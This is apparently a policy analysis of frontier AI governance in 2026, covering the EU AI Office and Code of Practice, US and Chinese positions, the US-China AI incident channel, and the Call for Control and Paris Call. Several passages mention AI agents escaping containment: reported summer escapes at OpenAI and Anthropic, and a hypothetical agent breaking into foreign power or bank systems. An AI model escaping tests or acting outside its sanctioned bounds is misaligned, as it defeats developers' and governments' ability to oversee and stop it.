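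They also have to define tiers of risk according to what a model can do, and say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers resemble the thresholds that ministers at Seoul planned but never produced. But each company defines its own, so two developers could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code also gives them two days to submit a first report if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules are much more exact than anything in a summit declaration, and an official can check whether a report arrived on time.

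OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, as Tech Policy Press noted. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, but the August requests also went to China, which shows that the Commission can use the law to question companies that did not join its voluntary code.

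Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but creates no separate legal duty. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act, but must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information.

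The Code may be starting to influence what officials think the law requires. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but the rule about external evaluators comes from the Code. If a court accepted Virkkunen's reading, Meta would have to follow part of the Code, which it refused to sign. Companies that expect this to happen may become more cautious about joining the next voluntary exercise.

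The Commission has since used the same method for a code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the time enforcement began, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But labelling costs a company much less than delaying a dangerous model.

### The Commission abroad

The Commission has to persuade other governments, because it cannot fine them for rejecting its proposals. Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the EU has endorsed the main text of every AI summit. The AI Office is a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes and, unlike most of the institutes, can penalise developers.

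Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the Call for Control, in which Norway, Finland and other countries ask for an international body to monitor AI safety. Her signature commits the Commission politically but not the EU's 27 member states, which each decide for themselves whether to sign. It also put the Commission publicly at odds with Donald Trump, who has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

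The Commission was less visible seven weeks later, when President Macron held the video meeting that produced the Paris Call. About 50 people took part, including the leaders of eight other countries, the American treasury secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The published list of participants included no official EU representatives, according to the dpa-AFX report *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026), although EU members France, Finland and the Netherlands were among the first six states to sign. On the same day, Virkkunen was in Lisbon, telling journalists about her questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

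dpa-AFX asked in a subheading whether Macron was going around the EU. The list alone cannot show that, because the Commission may have declined an invitation or followed the meeting without appearing on the list. Macron described AI as a risk to collective security, and EU governments keep responsibility for their own national security, which might explain why he invited leaders instead of the Commission. But the Paris Call asks for better independent evaluation and shared warnings about serious incidents, and the Commission already has legal powers in both areas. Leaving it out would make the promises harder to carry out in Europe.

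Divisions between Brussels and national governments also weaken the EU's position with Washington. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president still negotiates with other countries.

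### Do EU rules spread to other countries?

The Commission might influence the rest of the world without persuading any other government. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for how the size of the EU's market spreads its rules, as companies apply them worldwide and other governments copy them.

The Act applies to every advanced model on the European market, whether its provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco, as Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). Some of its effects should spread beyond Europe almost automatically, because a developer that improves its defences against theft, or removes a dangerous ability from a model before release, protects users elsewhere too. Reports to the AI Office will not spread in this way, because the Office must keep much of the information confidential.

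A company can also avoid a rule by offering fewer products in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Most of the large developers that signed the Code had begun writing safety frameworks before the Act applied to them, so it is difficult to tell how much the law has changed their practices.

Other governments show little sign yet of copying the Act's main duty on frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Some American states have passed frontier AI laws, but California's uses a different compute threshold. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported in September that the Act had gone from blueprint to cautionary tale, partly because fears about competitiveness had slowed it.

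Pressure from the United States could discourage the Commission from enforcing the AI Act and other countries from copying it. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets, The Next Web reported. The threat did not stop the Commission from sending its first requests for information under the AI Act the following month, including to American companies. But it has not yet had to decide whether to fine an American AI developer or ask it to withdraw a model. A smaller country considering a similar law would have even more reason to fear tariffs.

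The EU has also delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Critics can still cite the delay as evidence that the EU found its own law too burdensome, although the same amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

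Staffing more directly limits what the Commission can do about frontier AI. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began, or about four for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions. The scientific panel can help, but most of its members have other jobs. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

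More staff would also let the Office check what companies tell it. In November Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office now has the right to examine a model itself, but doing so for several of the world's largest AI developers at once would take far more than 40 people.

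## What do the United States and China accept and refuse?

The European Commission can fine American and Chinese developers, but their own governments have much more power over them. Anything the two governments refuse is therefore likely to be left out of an international agreement on frontier AI, or to have little effect if included. Both will endorse non-binding texts, and in 2026 they began talking to each other about dangerous AI incidents. The United States rejects any global regulator. China says it wants global governance, preferably under the UN, and objects to American controls on advanced chips.

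| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A global body with power over AI | Refuses | Has supported UN talks on an international institution, without offering it power over Chinese developers |
| Role of the UN | A place to share good practice | The main forum for governance |
| Summit declarations | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, but not in Paris | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not in Seoul |
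| Testing before release | Tests at home and expects to exchange methods with China | Supports shared testing in principle |
| Human control of weapons | Accepts it for nuclear weapons and says Xi agreed to it for other major military action | Accepts it for nuclear weapons and supports human control of AI in general |
| Limits on chip exports | Imposes them | Opposes them |

### How the American position changed

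Under President Biden, the United States helped start the international talks on AI safety. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and in March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors. The resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI but was not binding. The United States was content for the UN to set general expectations without the power to enforce them.

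The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement. Five months later, it published *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which argued that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The plan also called for American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. But it called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration did not deny that the models could be dangerous.

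Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, put the same view to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He opposed a global regulatory body and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation focused on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). This works well for a country where the developers are based, but a testing institute in Nairobi could learn the best methods and still have no right to examine an American model before its release.

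At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

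Leading American developers have asked for more than their government will accept. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Some members of Congress would go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but it is unclear how many of her colleagues agree.

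The administration's tone has also changed. In February 2025, Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 9 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the video meeting that produced the Paris Call. The next day he said in New York that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

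A government can join a meeting without committing to the text it produces. Still, the United States now discusses severe risk with its main rival, after avoiding the subject with its allies. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer may have contributed to this change. The United States still refuses to take orders from an international body, but this refusal is narrower than Vance's.

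### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

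Internal controls are a company's rules for its own staff, such as who may give an AI agent access to the internet during a test. An auditor checks whether staff follow the rules, and the directors on a board committee are responsible for reading the results. Publicly traded American companies already have all three for their accounts. Congress required them in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and made it a crime for a chief executive to knowingly certify false accounts.

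The accord has no such penalties. Financial auditors also follow detailed common standards, whereas experts have not agreed on how safe a frontier model should be. An auditor might therefore truthfully report that an AI company had followed its controls, even if the controls were weak.

Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Perhaps the accord requires less, or perhaps Meta cares more about its relations with Trump than about those with the Commission. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code but are not among the six companies in the accord.

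The American government can compel AI companies as well as seek promises from them. In June a letter from the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners. In September the White House chose a voluntary accord to address safety inside the companies, a problem that an export ban cannot solve. Other governments may benefit if an auditor finds a weakness before a model escapes, but they are not party to the accord and have no standing to complain if a company breaks it.

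### What China asks for

China's stated position has changed less. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI and opposed exclusive groups and barriers that keep other countries from developing the technology. In July 2024, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills and equipment. The United States co-sponsored it, within four months of China supporting a US resolution.

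China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. It has thirteen points, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI through better infrastructure, data, open-source software and aid to developing countries. It also calls for risk assessment, testing and the sharing of information about threats, and gives the UN a central role.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, similarly asked the Security Council in September 2026 for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Fu's "regulatory frameworks" could consist entirely of national laws, which Kratsios would not necessarily oppose, so the two speeches may conflict less than they appear to. None of China's main texts offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese models.

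Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches in Shenzhen, where Xi again called for AI to remain under human control. Their speeches do differ, but the question that matters most for frontier risk is whether an outsider may stop a dangerous model, and neither government has offered to give up any authority over that.

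China's preference for the UN also suits its interests, though the preference may still be sincere. Most UN members are developing countries whose support China wants, and China can veto any binding Security Council decision against it.

China objects most firmly to American export controls, which have restricted its access to advanced computing chips since 2022. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The United States argues that the controls protect its security, while China sees them as an attempt to hold back a competitor. They probably do both, which makes them hard to trade away in safety talks.

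### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so WAICO is more formal than the AI summits or the G20.

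WAICO's founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The United States did not join. China is currently the only founder with a leading frontier developer, and the others mostly want to use frontier models.

The agreement says that WAICO will promote international cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. It would be hard to tell whether an organisation had failed to meet these aims. Xinhua's reports on the launch don't mention voting rules, a budget, a date on which the agreement takes effect, or any power over developers. Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them, so the July ceremony may not have been the last step.

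China also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages fewer than eight places a year for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. Eight well-trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, but much depends on whether the training teaches them to test models or to install them.

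The Chinese government prefers the UN but founded WAICO outside it. WAICO's agreement includes a promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). From Beijing's point of view, rich countries already have the OECD and the G7, so developing countries may reasonably want a body of their own.

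Having WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai also gives China many of a summit host's advantages permanently. China will probably have more influence over WAICO's agenda than over the UN's. If WAICO develops its own tests or standards, developing countries might have to choose between them and those that American and European institutes use.

### AI at APEC and the G20

In 2026, China hosted APEC, a major economic forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, and the United States hosted the G20, another major economic forum. In May, the two countries agreed to support each other as hosts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

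*APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that leaders at the APEC summit on 18 and 19 November adopted a general statement, the Shenzhen Outlook, and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation. Xi asked for closer cooperation on AI and moving data across borders. As host, China treated AI mainly as a subject for economic cooperation, although Xi raised its dangers with Trump in private.

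Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Sputnik's summary of the declaration does not mention AI, though a commitment that people, not AI, must control any decision to launch would have been a natural addition.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami in mid-December. When the United States took over the presidency a year earlier, it chose three themes: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable energy with secure supply chains, and new technology. AI falls under the third theme, as something to promote, and the first discourages new rules for it. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of its presidency. Advocates of frontier safety can therefore expect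 more from the G20 that year.

### How the two rivals began to talk

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was fairly easy to promise, since neither leader had an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision. The agreement was not a treaty, and neither side could check that the other was complying.

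Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it a few days later, The Standard reported. The White House had not yet formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

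The first round took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. A few days later Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

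ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, but the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The name matters little, but since the two governments' accounts differ on something so simple, outsiders should be careful with what either says about harder issues.

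Both announcements say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. In his New York speech, Bessent added that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Chinese accounts say less about testing and more about cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough.

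The White House had promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that the two sides settled on 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that is a poor substitute for a working session on how to test models.

### Humans in military decisions

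On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached another agreement in Shenzhen, but his description of it changed during the interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

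The first version covers a drone that chooses one vehicle to attack, but the second might not, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved, but may not have time to check the machine's choices.

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xi's published remarks are about AI in general, not weapons. The Lima understanding was narrower but clearer, and both governments put it in writing. Until they do the same with this agreement, the report of it is best seen as an American official's account of a conversation.

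Even an unwritten understanding could be useful if it leads the two militaries to discuss where a human decision is essential. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Officials from both countries could develop such scenarios together without revealing much about their weapons.

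### What a two-party channel can do

The incident channel is for emergencies that a summit declaration could not address quickly enough. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers but could not tell whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would reassure Beijing in such a case.

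For the channel to help, the company must notice the escape and tell the American government. An American official must then reach a Chinese official with the authority to hold back a response, and the Chinese side must believe the explanation. Each of these steps can fail. The European Commission has found that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary.

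The last step is hard because a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. A promise to test may not convince a rival for the same reason. To be believed, Washington would need to do something an attacker would not want to do, such as shutting the agent down at once and handing over records that help the Chinese engineers remove it. Agreeing in advance which records to share would be a good use of the dialogue, and a smaller concession than limiting anyone's models.

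The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. They also have not defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, a hack that used AI, or a market crash. Without a definition, an official who doesn't want to report an embarrassing accident can decide it was not an incident.

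A two-party dialogue could also go beyond emergencies. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They are better placed than any summit to do this because each can give orders to its own developers. If they agreed on a minimum set of tests, they could impose it at home without waiting for a treaty or anyone else's consent.

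Trump and Xi will have met four times between May and December 2026, whereas the AI summits now take place about once a year. In bilateral talks, officials can also tell a trusted counterpart things they would not say in front of a hundred delegations.

The main obstacle is that each side may value its lead in AI more than it fears an accident. Bessent said that American labs needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he believes that, the two countries are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game, and more trust alone will not persuade Washington to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable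 future. Both judgements seem right, because a government that feels secure has less to fear from talks but also less reason to accept limits.

The dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks, although this gives AI safety the attention of senior officials. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue in a dispute over chips or tariffs. The two sides would be wise to agree to keep the incident channel open even if the rest of the dialogue is suspended, since they are most likely to misread an accident when relations are bad.

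### What it leaves out for everyone else

Other countries take no part in the dialogue and have no right to its alerts. If an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank and a Chinese bank on the same day, the United States might warn China but not Kenya. Similarly, if a Chinese open-weight model had a dangerous flaw, China might warn only the United States, even though users in dozens of countries might be running the model.

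The agenda will also reflect the two participants' worries. Both fear terrorists, escaped AI agents and accidental war. Neither has much reason to discuss the concentration of power, because they hold that power. They might agree on rules that protect their own developers from new competitors and present them as safety measures. A third country that never saw the text would find it hard to tell such rules from real safety measures.

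A deal between two powers can still lead to a wider one. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced plans to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, which helped nearly every country reach the Paris climate agreement a year later. Other governments had less reason to hold back once the two largest emitters had announced their plans. Frontier AI is even more concentrated in the two countries than emissions were, so an American-Chinese agreement on testing would probably influence other governments even more.

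The same history shows how fragile such a deal can be, since the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. The AI dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi getting on well. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump had only about two years left in office. Other governments could make the arrangement more durable by asking for a published definition of an incident and a copy of any alert about a model in use in their countries. Both requests would be easy for Washington and Beijing to meet.

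## What did other governments ask for in autumn 2026, and could an international body follow?

Most governments have no authority over a leading AI developer and no channel for receiving warnings from Washington or Beijing. In autumn 2026, some of them published two appeals about frontier AI. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control in New York on 21 September, and France collected the first signatures for the Paris Call on 9 November. Neither is legally binding. The leaders who signed the Call for Control mostly ask others to act, while in the Paris Call companies make promises of their own. The Call for Control goes further than any summit declaration by suggesting an international institution for frontier AI.

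### How the two appeals came about

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to alarm inside the AI industry by contacting leaders in other countries and preparing to raise the subject at the UN. In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about how fast AI was developing. Støre said that if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

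The comparison also shows his problem. Governments can intervene in the arms industry because they license its exports and buy most of what it makes, but Norway has no such leverage over a company in San Francisco.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together "like-minded" ministers on 18 September, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Three days later, shortly before Trump received Xi in Washington, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control. Stubb argued that guardrails would benefit both the United States and China, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico. Guterres welcomed the call the same day, and the UN Scientific Panel released a brief on the risk of losing human control,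 according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The Paris Call grew out of the G7 summit at Evian, France, where political leaders and heads of AI companies talked on 17 June. ABC Color reports that Macron's November meeting followed up on those contacts. France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the week before the summit, the Canadian Prime Minister's office listed coordination on AI safety among France's priorities, along with economic imbalances and economic security.

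Europeans had another reason to talk about AI at Evian, since the American government's letter had led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone five days earlier. But the clauses the Élysée announced in November are about dangerous models, and none would stop a government from cutting off foreign customers again.

Only two G7 countries, Canada and France, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the meeting, and the list of participants included no German or Italian leader. Because the Call was an open appeal, France could publish it without waiting for the United States to agree.

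### What each appeal asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) ends with three requests: one to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN member states. The Paris Call contains both joint promises and separate ones for developers and policymakers.

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should have mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators | Developers will help qualified independent experts evaluate their models |
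| Other duties of companies | Transparent safety protocols | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; have a way to shut systems down; strengthen internal oversight |
| Common standards | Governments and regional bodies should develop and coordinate them | Governments, developers and researchers will build a shared framework for testing and managing risk |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories will improve warnings and reporting, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation |
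| Test results | Governments should strengthen transparency in general | Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public repository |
| Other tasks for governments | Give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Set up safe channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm |
| United Nations | Member states should explore creating an institution | No separate request announced |
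| Deadlines and penalties | None | None announced |

The request for "mandatory" testing in the Call for Control is puzzling because it is addressed to companies, and only a public authority can make testing mandatory for a company. No company signed the call, but the leaders who did could propose such laws at home.

Both appeals also leave their most important terms undefined. A developer could give an outside expert one week with a finished model, through the same interface that customers use, and call this "sufficient access". But the expert could not switch off the safeguards to see what the model is capable of. A strict definition would cover how long evaluators get, which versions they may test and whether they can publish what they find. Somebody also has to decide which results are too sensitive for the Paris Call's repository, and if that is the developer, it could withhold the most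 worrying ones.

The promise to shut systems down cannot cover weights that are already public. Two signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, have published the weights of some of their models, and another, Hugging Face, distributes weights for thousands of developers.

Policymakers who signed the Paris Call promised to clarify responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. They want to protect victims and give companies legal certainty, and those aims can conflict. Nuclear treaties from the 1960s settled a similar conflict by making the operator of a plant pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, but usually only up to a limit. A limit on claims against AI developers would make it easier for them to buy insurance, but might leave the victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

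Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris Call would never work without regulators and people to follow it up, though he had no complaint about its contents (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The Élysée's communiqué contained no sanctions or timetable, as Libnanews noted, and without a timetable observers cannot tell when a signatory is late.

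Neither appeal calls for pausing or slowing development. This probably made both easier to sign, but they ask for much less than some people inside the industry wanted.

### Who signed, and when?

The published list of 21 September shows that 20 states signed the Call for Control. It has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Reports of the launch gave different totals. DCNews gave 22 states, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 plus the Commission, and *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gave 20.

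Eleven of the 20 were European. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but no Latin American country did. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By 20 November the reported total was 32 states and the Commission.

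The Paris Call started on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to NTV. France was the only one of these states that had not already signed the Call for Control. By the start of December, 18 leaders had reportedly signed the Paris Call. If these are all leaders of states, the number of governments supporting it roughly tripled within a month.

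The Paris Call was different because companies signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, but Google and Meta did not, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted. No Chinese developer was on the first list either. Several of the smaller signatories come from countries whose governments did not sign that day: Synthesia is British, Black Forest Labs German, Sakana AI Japanese and Domyn Italian. Perhaps a young company has more to gain than a government from appearing next to OpenAI on a list of responsible developers.

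Macron wrote that he had won commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV (2026), but the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part and were not among the first signatories. Global News counted Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the list Canada published. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

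### What leverage do these states have?

A government that cannot command a frontier developer can still gain from convening. It can raise a subject with the governments that do have power and show that others share its concern. It can also have a text ready for when those governments want one, perhaps after a serious accident. Drafting a one-page appeal costs very little compared with building a model.

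In 1997, Norway and Canada helped lead a similar campaign for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but more than 160 countries eventually joined and trade in the weapons nearly stopped. The precedent is weaker than it looks because many of the countries that banned landmines had mines to destroy, whereas most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier model to give up. Governments can also abandon a commitment when they feel threatened, as Finland did when it left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia.

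Governments' strongest leverage over developers is access to customers. Macron has proposed making the Paris Call's principles, which are now voluntary, a condition of market access. The first 20 states behind the Call for Control make up roughly 15 per cent of the world economy. A developer could do without customers in Bahrain or Iceland, but would be reluctant to lose those in Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia together.

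However, each country would have to pass its own rule, and France could not do so alone. The EU AI Act sets common conditions for selling general-purpose models across the EU, partly to stop member states from adding their own. Macron would therefore need the Commission, which was not listed as a participant in his meeting. He could act faster by refusing to buy AI for French ministries from companies that had not signed.

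Some signatories have other kinds of leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies, including shares in Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta, and it can vote at their annual meetings. But the Netherlands already limits ASML's exports to China under American pressure, so it would struggle to use export limits against American companies, and Norway has tried to keep its fund out of foreign policy.

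Canada's position is more mixed. Prime Minister Mark Carney named the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. This overstated the standing of France and Canada, whose best-known developers fall below the Californian compute threshold. His government has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, as Global News reported, and is putting $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Karadeglija. Cohere and LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, both signed the Paris Call. Canada is therefore funding both a company that a strict rule would burden and research that such a rule might help.

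States could also set up a frontier AI developer together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a policy note by Bengio and several research institutes, which urges countries to pool computing power, data and talent. If this worked, the partners would have a model that they could test and, if necessary, switch off. But they would also add another competitor to the AI race and have a financial stake in its success.

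Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to advance international standards, with help from Britain's AI Security Institute, while encouraging uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. They plan to work on compatible standards, exchange staff, coordinate some evaluations and share sensitive information through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

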